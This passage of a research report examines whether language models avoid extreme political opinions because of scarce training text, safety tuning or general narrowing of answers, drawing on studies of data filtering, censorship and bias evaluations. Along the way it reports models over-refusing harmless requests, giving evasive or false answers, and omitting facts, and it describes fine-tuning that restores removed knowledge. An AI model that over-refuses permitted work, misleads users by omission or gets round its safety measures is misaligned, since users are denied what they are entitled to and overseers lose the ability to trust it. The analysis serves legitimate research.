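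Another count suggests the rate could be much higher. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections based on it, C4 and FineWeb. They found that 0.2% to 0.3% of the pages promoted hate or violence, four to six times the rate in Dolma. Their category is broader and includes targeted harassment, but their method found only 61% of such pages when tested against human labels. Using 0.3% instead of 1 in 2,000 raises the estimate to about 1 in 20 politically engaged documents.

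If a base model reproduced these shares exactly, a thousand political texts it wrote without any other cue would include 8 to 50 extremist or hateful ones. A user who tried a few dozen prompts could easily see none at the lower rate, but a company whose model answers millions of questions would see many.

### Where the argument is weaker

A view can make up a tiny share of the training data and still appear often enough for a model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues show that base models are bound to make errors about arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data, such as a stranger's birthday, whereas large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. An extremist ideology that appears in hundreds of thousands of documents is much more like Einstein's birthday than a stranger's. Scarcity can therefore explain why a model rarely volunteers such views, but it doesn't explain well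 why a model would be unable to express them. If a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out extreme views, that would suggest the model learned them in pretraining.

Models can also learn about extreme views from people who reject them. In FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues found that 3.5% of pages discussed hate and violence neutrally or critically, while 0.3% promoted them. For conspiracy theories, misinformation and similar material, the figures were 2.1% and 0.6%. A model can learn what extremists believe from news reports and academic studies while seeing few examples of people endorsing those beliefs. This supports the scarcity explanation for endorsements. Searching for an ideology's name or slogans would therefore greatly overestimate how much text promotes it.

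A more serious problem is that extremist text is only a small part of what counts as extreme opinion. Half of the respondents in Gallup's abortion poll chose one end of the scale or the other, and neither position requires hatred or violence. An article calling for abortion to be legal in every case would count as left-leaning in the data of Ceron and colleagues and would not appear in the count of extremist documents. The estimate of 1 in 120 therefore cannot show that extreme opinions in general are rare in political writing, and they could be many times more common than that.

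Extreme views may even be more common in writing than in surveys, because some people write far more than others. If 5% of people held an extreme view and each wrote ten times as much as everyone else, they would produce about a third of the text. Filters for quality and duplicates might remove some of it, and developers may deliberately remove more. Even so, the number of people who hold a view doesn't reliably indicate how often it appears in the training data.

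Models' opinions seem to match their training text more closely than they match public opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared eight tuned models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with a survey of Americans and with documents on the same subjects in several corpora. The answers of two Olmo models correlated with the opinions in Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the survey. Xu and colleagues also cite research showing that online content overrepresents some viewpoints. However, they measured the average position of the documents, so they did not test whether radicals in particular write more.

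Scarcity also does not easily explain why models' answers vary so little. About 36% of the politically engaged documents in Dolma 3 lean right. A model that reproduced this share would often give conservative answers, but the tuned model text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option in the Pew surveys. OpenAI has not released that model's training data, and a document's overall leaning is not the same as an answer to a survey question. Still, web text is unlikely to be 99% unanimous on so many questions that divide Americans, so its slant can explain which answer a model prefers but not why the model gives the other options almost no probability.

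### What scarcity predicts for base models

If scarcity is the main cause, a base model should seldom give extreme answers without a cue in the prompt, so safety tuning would have few to remove. A drop from 8 extreme answers per thousand before tuning to none after it would fit this prediction, but a drop from 300 to none would not, because it would mean the base model had learned extreme opinions and gave them readily.

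How often a base model gives extreme opinions should also depend on the subject. It should often support legal abortion in all circumstances if many writers do, and seldom call for zero immigration if few writers do. If it avoided extreme views equally on both subjects, something other than the frequency of each view would be affecting its answers. Adding documents that express a rare opinion should make the model express it more often, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. Writing the prompt in the style of a group that holds the opinion should have the same effect without any new training.

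These predictions need careful testing because a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Ceron and colleagues found that base models gave weaker and less consistent positions than tuned ones, and attributed this to trouble following the instructions. Inconsistent answers can look like open-mindedness when they are random. On a five-point scale, random choice would put 40% of the answers at the two ends, which a researcher might mistake for extreme opinions that tuning later removed.

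A survey question followed by lettered options resembles an exam more than a political argument, so the model's answer may reflect how exam questions are usually answered. A fairer test would present the same issue in several forms, such as a news article, a forum post and an interview. It would then compare the probability the model gives each view in each form with how often that view appears in training text of the same kind.

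## Extreme text removed before training begins

The share of extreme text in a training corpus depends on what people write and what the developer removes. Nikolaev and Mattheis found about 1 extremist or hateful document in 2,000 in Dolma, but its makers had already filtered it, so the original rate may have been higher. If a developer removes such text to make a model safer, the base model will seldom express extremist views, as the scarcity explanation predicts, but the cause is a safety decision. Comparing the model before and after tuning can't reveal that cause, because both versions learned from the same filtered text.

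### How a filter chooses

Anthropic tested a filter to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers trained a small language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, used it to score every document in the pretraining data, and dropped those above a threshold. They then trained one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

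With the filter's threshold at 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The best classifier on test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the filter stopped working and the model's dangerous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real web pages.

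Every threshold is a compromise. Suppose that 10 million documents include 5,000 extremist ones, the rate in Dolma. The error rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Extremist documents removed | Extremist documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 9,995 |
| Low: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4,500 | 500 | 99,950 |

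At the low threshold, about 96% of the removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents far outnumbered extremist ones before filtering. The harmless documents the filter removes are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a classifier tends to make mistakes on text that resembles its target, such as a furious but non-violent post about immigration. A filter for extremist text can therefore unintentionally reduce the number of extreme opinions in the training data.

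Researchers have set very different thresholds for removing toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the strictest filter removed any text that an automatic tool rated more than 5% likely to be toxic. One of the filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had a threshold of 95% and kept 99.1% of the Pile. That filter only slightly lowered the model's score for toxic output after toxic prompts, from 88.9 to 85.6.

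### Whose text the filters remove

Early filters often relied on lists of banned words. The makers of the web corpus C4 removed any document that contained a word from such a list. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it included "sex". This filter could remove a page of medical advice, but it would keep a polite essay calling for an end to all immigration.

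*BLOOM* (2022), which describes an open multilingual model, cites an audit showing that a blocklist against pornography also suppressed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. It also notes that when developers selected text by treating links from Reddit as a sign of quality, the resulting models favoured views centred on the United States.

Later filters have not solved this problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The methods reduced harmful content but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. The study did not measure opinions, but removing a group's text also makes a view rarer if that view is common mainly within the group.

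Toxicity filters respond mainly to tone, so propaganda written like a news report can get through, and some evidently has. Fortune (2026) describes research in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

Filters with no safety purpose may remove more opinion than those designed for safety. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether outsiders could get text into a training corpus by planting it on web pages. The researchers applied the filters from Dolma 3, including a quality classifier with a separate threshold for each topic. They estimated that 5.5% of the planted text that survived extraction from the page would also pass the filters. Ordinary people's comments may be removed at a similar rate because they often appear on the same kinds of pages,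 but the study did not measure this.

It is hard to predict which views a quality filter will favour. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the classifier had learned to associate quality with short text. If radicals write longer texts than moderates, such a filter would remove more of their work regardless of its content. But in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, quality filters made the model produce more toxic text, which surprised the researchers.

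### Rewriting unsafe text

A developer can also rewrite a document to keep its information but change its point of view. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the unsafe ones as lessons, podcasts and conversations. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into articles explaining why the request was wrong. They also put warning tags in unsafe text so that software could steer the trained model away from writing similar text.

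They measured how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests after safety tuning and a further round of training on mathematics problems. They included the mathematics training because even harmless extra training can weaken safety tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
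| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral explanations as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Most of the safety improvement came from text added to the corpus, including refusals like those developers normally teach in tuning. A base model trained this way may decline a request before any tuning, so if it does not express a view, that would not prove the view was rare in the original web text.

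In one of their examples, rewriting turned a neutral document into one with an opinion. The original page is an image archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It states the facts without endorsing the killings. In the new version, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were hurtful and connected to racism. That message is hard to object to, but if a developer rewrote political manifestos the same way, the model would learn what radicals believe almost entirely from people who disagree with them.

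### Facts that are slow to relearn

The strongest evidence that filtering can leave a lasting gap comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. Their full filter has two stages. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no blocked term, so it stays. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains one and goes to a classifier, which approves it. The classifier rejects a text that lists the steps for creating a pathogen. (The examples are simplified, since in practice a document needed two blocked terms to reach the classifier.)

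For the main pretraining data, the team removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. Much of the removed text was harmless, yet the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The best versions scored close to chance on questions about the filtered subject.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific papers, over about 10,000 steps. Accuracy rose but stayed below that of the model trained on unfiltered data. By contrast, earlier methods that hide knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It failed quickly even when the model was further trained on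 Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats.

This difference suggests a test. If a model's knowledge is only suppressed, a little extra training should bring it back. If the knowledge is absent, the model has to learn it from the new examples, which takes much longer. For opinions, fast recovery would point to suppression, and slow recovery to scarcity, whether natural or due to a filter.

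The filtered models relearned slowly. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, describes them as resistant but does not expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data. They also answered nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so 10,000 steps is not necessarily a general boundary between absent and hidden knowledge.

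### Why opinions may be different

Opinions are usually much easier for a model to put together without having read them than facts about a virus, which can be impossible to work out. A model that knows what immigration is, and has read that some countries stop imports completely, can write "we should stop all immigration" even if no document in its training data says so. It would still lack a tendency to endorse the view, but a small amount of training may be enough to create one.

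O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. They suspect that filtering works well only for knowledge. When they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that, up to a point, the 4chan posts that made their base model more toxic also made the toxicity easier to remove, and the steered models ended up less toxic than those trained without the posts.

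An experiment with political text supports the distinction. According to Fortune, researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its training data contained almost no Chinese state media. After they trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

That is fast, but 80% is a smaller change than it seems, because the new model would have given the friendlier answer about half the time, leaving ties aside, even if the extra training had done nothing. A friendlier answer also need not be an extreme one, and Llama 2's original training data probably included coverage of Beijing's positions from other countries' newspapers. Even so, a few thousand examples were enough to teach the model a viewpoint that had almost no direct support in that data.

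Light fine-tuning is a less reliable test of whether a model had already learned an extreme opinion, because the model may learn the opinion from the fine-tuning itself. If the opinion appeared only after many examples, that would still be good evidence that the model had not learned it before. A fairer experiment would train two base models, one with endorsements of a particular view in its data and one without, then tune them identically and count how many examples each needed before it expressed the view. If both needed about the same number, the speed at which a view appears would be weak evidence of what other models had learned.

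### Charged words in base models

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial developer has filtered. In 2025, EleutherAI wrote that none of the companies that reported filtering for safety had described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. Outsiders can still look for traces of filtering in the base models that companies release.

In April 2026, the website Morgin.ai published an article called *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*. Its main claim, quoted in the summary *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, is that where a charged word would fit, a base model trained on safety-filtered text gives it only a fraction of the probability that a model trained on open data does. Morgin.ai calls this gap "the flinch" and measured it in seven base models from five laboratories. In one test sentence, a family "faces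 immediate _____ without any legal recourse", and the charged word is "deportation".

The project began as an attempt to profit from a betting market on which words White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt would use in briefings. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" model (one altered so that it no longer refuses requests) to imitate her, but it kept softening her language. This seems to conflict with how quickly Llama 2 picked up Beijing's views, but it is a single failed attempt, and copying someone's exact words is harder than leaning towards a position.

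Readers of the Hacker News forum, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, pointed out that the study apparently had no neutral words for comparison. If models also gave low probabilities to "sausage" or "cauliflower", the gap would have nothing to do with controversy. The readers also found it unclear how likely "deportation" ought to be, since "eviction" fits the sentence equally well. They added that the models learned from different data, so their probabilities would differ even if no developer had filtered anything for safety.

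The measurement is therefore at best weak evidence that some of the moderation in chatbots' language is there before tuning, because differences in sources, languages, quality filters or model size could produce the same result. One reader noted that the gap was widest for sexual words. Filters against adult websites would explain that, and they have little to do with political opinion. Isolating the effect of safety filtering would require training two models that differ only in that filtering, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and comparing the probabilities they give to charged and neutral words.

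### Training on text written by other models

Rare views can also disappear when models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose each text a model writes has a 1% chance of expressing a certain view. The chance that none of 200 texts express it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none do, a new model trained only on those texts would have no example of the view to learn from.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse this process mathematically, treating the data as points drawn from a bell curve. If each generation learns only from the previous generation's output, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Keeping all the earlier data, including the original human data, prevents this. With *n* new samples per round, the variance settles on average at

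sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

of its original value, which is about 99% when *n* is 200.

That protection fails if someone selects the new samples by a narrow standard of quality. Qiao and colleagues prove that when each round keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance falls to zero even though the original data stays in the mix. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds. If that power were −0.5, for example, the variance after 1,000 rounds would be a tenth of what it was after ten.

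The paper mainly concerns institutions such as hospitals and banks, which have little data to check against, and its proofs do not cover political opinions. Real developers also train far fewer generations than this and keep adding new human text. But they do select their training text, and the Olmo 3 quality classifier, which was trained partly on chatbot conversations, may favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers. Maini and colleagues used a small Llama model to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and the Llama model's habits became part of the new model's pretraining.

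A view can become rarer in a single generation of training data. Suppose that 15% of human-written texts about immigration call for removing all limits, but only 1% of chatbot-written ones do. If chatbots write 30% of the next training corpus, the view's share falls to 10.8%. The next base model would then give the view less probability, even before any tuning. If the first chatbots avoided the view because of safety tuning, that tuning would have made the view scarcer in the next model's training data.

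## The case that safety tuning suppresses extreme opinions

Safety tuning plausibly suppresses extreme opinions, since developers say they want chatbots to avoid taking sides on contested questions. It is harder to establish how much of the moderation in chatbots' answers comes from this tuning.

### Three ways to withhold an opinion

Suppose a user asks whether the country should remove all limits on immigration, and 150 of 1,000 replies from the base model would be yes. Tuning can replace that answer in three ways, shown here with invented replies.

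| Behaviour | What the chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| Refusal | It does not give opinions on political questions. |
| Balanced survey | Supporters point to growth and freedom of movement, critics to wages and public services, and the answer depends on what the user values. |
| Softened answer | The country would gain from admitting more people, within limits it can manage. |

Developers can teach refusals directly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, lists the usual methods, including fine-tuning on safety examples and reinforcement learning that rewards refusing the right requests. Such training often makes the model also refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

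A model learns to give a balanced survey of opinions when raters, or a language model grading by written rules, score such a survey above a one-sided reply. Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism", which is similar to Overton pluralism, and concede that people disagree about what is reasonable. Extreme views are the most likely to be judged unreasonable, so a survey can omit them and still look balanced.

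Tuning can soften a model's opinions without an explicit rule if raters slightly prefer arguments that concede something to the other side. The softened views are still opinions because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, moderate views are political positions too.

Refusals are the easiest of the three to count, but counting only them can be very misleading. Suppose the thousand replies after tuning consist of 40 refusals, 700 balanced surveys, 250 calls for moderate changes and 10 calls to remove all limits. The refusal rate is only 4%, but extreme answers have fallen from 150 to 10. Even if every refusal replaced an extreme answer, refusals would account for only 40 of the 140-answer drop.

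Some evasions also don't look like refusals. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told only that schools teach children aged 5 to 18. Searching the replies for apologies would miss this one.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers have listed political opinion as a sensitive subject since at least 2021. One list from that year, written for tuning language models, also included terrorism, drugs and physical health, and gave the model a position on each main subject. The model was to be nonpartisan on politics unless a view undermined human rights or the law. The entry on injustice included the caveat that taking no position is a position.

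OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, sets a similar default. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should still say plainly that slavery is wrong if asked whether slavery should be legal. When it describes several views, it should give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

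That last rule matters for extreme opinions. If the space given to a view depended only on how many people accept it, a view held by 5% of people would get about 15 words of a 300-word reply. A reader could easily miss it, even though the reply included it. A popular extreme position, such as legal abortion under any circumstances, would get much more space.

Users and developers can change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and an acceptable reply is that it has no opinion but can present various perspectives. When an app's developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the correct reply to the same question begins with "No" and argues that the policy contradicts itself. OpenAI's staff wrote these examples, so they are not test results, but they show that OpenAI expects the model to be able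 to argue a view that it withholds by default.

OpenAI also wants its models to argue for positions anywhere on the spectrum when a user asks, including a three-storey limit on all city buildings. A model that refuses to argue that Stalin was a good leader violates OpenAI's rules. The approved answer lists his achievements, but softens the case by first saying that they did not necessarily make him morally good and that his regime killed millions.

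The firm prohibitions are narrower. The model must not praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, so it should refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS. It also must not demean people for characteristics such as race or religion. If models followed the rules exactly, they would refuse many requests for extremist text but omit other extreme opinions only from their default answers. OpenAI states that no topic is off limits, arguing that refusing to discuss a divisive subject favours the status quo.

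OpenAI has since changed the rules, though apparently not on this point. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that covered teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, and they mention no change on politics.

Models do not always follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all the text-based parts of the Model Spec. A language model graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. Few of the Spec's rules concern politics. Guo and Wolfe also warn against reading much into the absolute figures, because the conversations do not reflect how often each situation comes up.

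According to Fisher and colleagues, Anthropic has used system prompts, not only tuning, to tell its models to avoid subjective political questions. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could express the withheld opinions when used without the prompt. Researchers who test only the finished chatbot would wrongly attribute the prompt's effect to tuning.

### How OpenAI scores political bias

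OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the border is what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question is why the military is not making the border safer when the country is "being invaded".

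GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another without being asked to, and refusing without a valid reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare. The most common faults were personal opinions, uneven coverage and emotional escalation, and the models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

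This scoring penalises moderate opinions as well as extreme ones. A reply that abortion should be legal with some limits expresses a personal view, as does a reply that it should be legal in every case. Training towards a low score would therefore produce balanced surveys of views rather than centrist opinions. Those surveys might still omit extreme positions, because the rule on coverage applies only to "legitimate" viewpoints and leaving out both ends of the spectrum would not favour either side.

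OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, though. If 1% were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those. Aldahoul and colleagues' judges found that 19% of ChatGPT's replies to real political questions took a side. The two figures measure different things, since a reply can take a side without being biased if the user asked for one side or the evidence favours it. But the gap is wide enough that the 0.01% estimate is poor evidence that ChatGPT almost never takes sides.

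### Models under Chinese censorship rules

Outsiders usually have to guess why a model avoids a subject, but the Chinese government has published its requirements. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

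In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. They counted a short reply with a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and they called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. These are the results for questions in Chinese.

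| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between BaiChuan and DeepSeek |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–2.8% | 6–10% |

Refusals alone are an incomplete measure of censorship. BaiChuan refused most often, but DeepSeek gave false or empty answers far more often. Some of these answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship praised the government for keeping the internet clean and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

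Training data could explain part of the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese-language text. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the only cause, the models should have refused much less often in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

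The study also separately analyzed 30 of its 145 questions, which covered subjects that censors were less likely to restrict. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often and came closer to the American ones. A general lack of skill or money would have affected both kinds of question. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, but it also came from a university, which may have mattered as much as its release date.

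Pan and Xu conclude that state regulation is probably an important cause, though they stress that a comparison of existing models cannot prove it. They have strong evidence that somebody restricted these models deliberately, but weaker evidence that tuning was the method. The 2023 rules cover training data as well as the screening and retraining of models. The regulator also reported that during a 2025 enforcement campaign, BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters. Filtering both Chinese and English text before pretraining could produce the same pattern in both languages.

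Some of the errors also look more like ignorance than concealment. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Tuning the model to hide information about Liu could have produced that answer, but so could training it on almost no text about him. Most of the questions also concerned people and events, so the study shows that developers can suppress a subject, but not that they suppress extreme opinions about it.

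### Refusals and omissions across fourteen models

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues looked for both open and hidden restrictions. They asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, which they call "hard censorship". They use the term loosely and do not assume that anyone intended the censorship.

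The wording of a refusal can indicate its source. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model, while refusals worded differently each time more likely come from tuning. GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sberbank, refused 33.5% of requests in Russian, nearly always with stock wording. Google's Gemini refused 0.1% of English requests with its adjustable safety filters off and 4.6% with the default filters on, although the two tests used different versions of Gemini. Many of the refusals from the models with the highest refusal rates therefore came from filters rather than tuning.

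Models often refused a larger share of requests about people from their developer's own country. DeepSeek refused 5.8% of requests about people born in China and no more than 1.3% for any other region. Gemini, with its default filters, most often refused requests about people from the United States and other developed countries.

"Soft censorship" in this study means leaving out something that at least 80% of the models mention, such as an accusation of war crimes. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan never refused to describe a Chinese-born figure, but it left out a widely reported accusation for three of the nine who had one. That sample is too small for the result to be more than a hint. Noels and colleagues add that the models with the most omissions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote shorter answers, which can leave things out simply because they are short.

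Comparing models with one another also cannot detect the suppression of an extreme opinion if all developers tuned their models to avoid it. A statement that nearly every model leaves out never reaches the 80% threshold, so its absence does not count as an omission. Measuring that kind of suppression requires an outside standard, such as the base model's answers or a survey of people.

### Guardrails and neutral labels

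Safety tuning might also affect how models read other people's opinions. For *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) used more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine that they had collected earlier from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Experts judged most of the posts to be pro-Russian, but GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral. Rogers and Zhang then gave the same task to four open models and compared the results with the strength of each model's guardrails, meaning the tuning and instructions that keep its output inoffensive.

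They judged that strength by how often each model declined to complete openings that invite stereotypes about more than 170 social groups, such as "why do older men". Meta's Llama 2 was the most cautious, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four models labelled most posts neutral, and the more cautious a model was, the more often it did so.

The order of the models fits the suppression explanation, but it is weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and these models differed in much more than their guardrails. The sizes of the effects count against the explanation. Falcon often completed the stereotypes with offensive text, yet it labelled nearly as many posts neutral as Llama 2 did. If guardrails were the main cause, Falcon's labels should have been much closer to the experts' labels.

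The task itself may explain more. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that do not assign blame. One post that the experts called pro-Russian reported that Hungary would not support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy, which is a factual update when taken alone. The experts knew which stories Russian propaganda often repeated, and the models may have missed that context. The models also made plain mistakes. For example, Mistral and Falcon labelled as pro-Ukrainian a story about a British man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee and later split up with her.

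### Moderate answers without refusals

The main objection to the suppression explanation is that models seem moderate even when they refuse almost nothing. Refusals were rare in the replies about political figures, in OpenAI's own test, and among some of the tuned models in the Pew surveys. Those tuned models' answers still varied far less than people's, and safety tuning could not explain so large a gap if it worked mainly through refusals.

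A model can also withhold an opinion by giving a balanced survey or a softened answer, which partly answers the objection that models rarely refuse. OpenAI prefers these responses to a refusal on many subjects, so its rules should produce a low refusal rate even if they remove most of the opinions a model would otherwise state. On this view, the decline of refusals in newer models could mean that they suppress opinions more politely and that users are less likely to notice.

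However, treating every moderate answer as a suppressed extreme one makes the suppression explanation impossible to refute. When a chatbot says that the country should admit more immigrants within manageable limits, readers can't tell from that sentence whether the model could have given a more radical answer. A model trained on moderate text would say the same thing, and so would one whose tuning had narrowed its answers on every subject.

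Rules against taking sides explain well why a chatbot surveys the arguments in open conversation, but they explain less well why the model picks the same side nearly every time on multiple-choice tests. A rule against stating opinions gives no reason to choose the liberal option with 99% probability, nor does it explain why models avoided the ends of the scale in the questionnaire about work.

The case for suppression is therefore most convincing where a developer has a known reason to restrict a subject and the model treats that subject differently from similar ones. The Chinese models and requests for terrorist propaganda both meet these conditions. The published rules would lead a chatbot to withhold its own opinion by default on a lawful but unpopular position about taxes or immigration, but they give it no reason to refuse to argue that position for a user who asks.

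### What suppression predicts

If safety tuning is why models rarely give extreme opinions, its effects should be strongest on sensitive subjects. To test this, a researcher could measure how often a model gives uncommon answers before and after tuning, both on politics and on a harmless subject such as cat names. The figures below are invented.

| Uncommon answers | Before tuning | After, if suppression is the cause | After, if narrowing is the cause |
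|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration policy | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Names for a cat | 20% | 18% | 3% |

In the suppression column, the figure for immigration falls by 18 percentage points and the figure for cat names falls by 2, so about 16 points of the fall are specific to the sensitive subject. In the narrowing column, both figures fall by the same amount. A researcher who looked only at immigration would see almost the same fall in both cases. Real results may well lie in between, since tuned models lose variety on some tasks unrelated to politics.

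The effect should also be strongest for the views that developers target. Suppose calls for violence against a minority and calls to abolish income tax were equally rare in the training text. Scarcity alone would make them about equally rare in a model's output. Under OpenAI's rules, tuning should almost eliminate the calls for violence, while the model should still argue for abolishing income tax when asked, but not by default.

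If safety tuning suppresses extreme opinions, they should become rarer as the model goes through the stages that contain safety examples. But comparing the model before and after each stage can't show that the safety examples caused the change, because they are mixed with many others. A better experiment would tune the same base model twice, once with the safety examples and once with harmless replacements, and compare the opinions in each version's output.

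Finally, if safety tuning suppresses a view, that view should still exist inside the model. Researchers might detect it in the model's internal activity when it refuses, or restore it by undoing the part of the tuning that causes refusals. Prompting alone is a less conclusive test, because a model told to answer as an opponent of affirmative action may be revealing a view that tuning had suppressed, or may be assembling one from the instruction and its general knowledge of the debate.

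## The case that tuning narrows every kind of answer

A chatbot's answers can lose variety even on subjects that no developer has a reason to restrict. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows five replies to a request for a joke about cars. All five are the same joke, in which a car gets a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road.

Preference optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into an answer the model gives almost every time. According to the narrowing explanation, this process removed other jokes about cars, which no safety rule forbids, and also removes uncommon opinions.

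### What preference optimisation aims for

Preference optimisation tries to raise the model's reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, it looks for the answer distribution π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned distribution has moved from the base one. It is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. A larger β shrinks this penalty and so means stronger tuning. Many papers define β the other way round, and the values below are converted to this convention.

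At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. For two answers with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, base probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂, and tuned probabilities π₁ and π₂, this means

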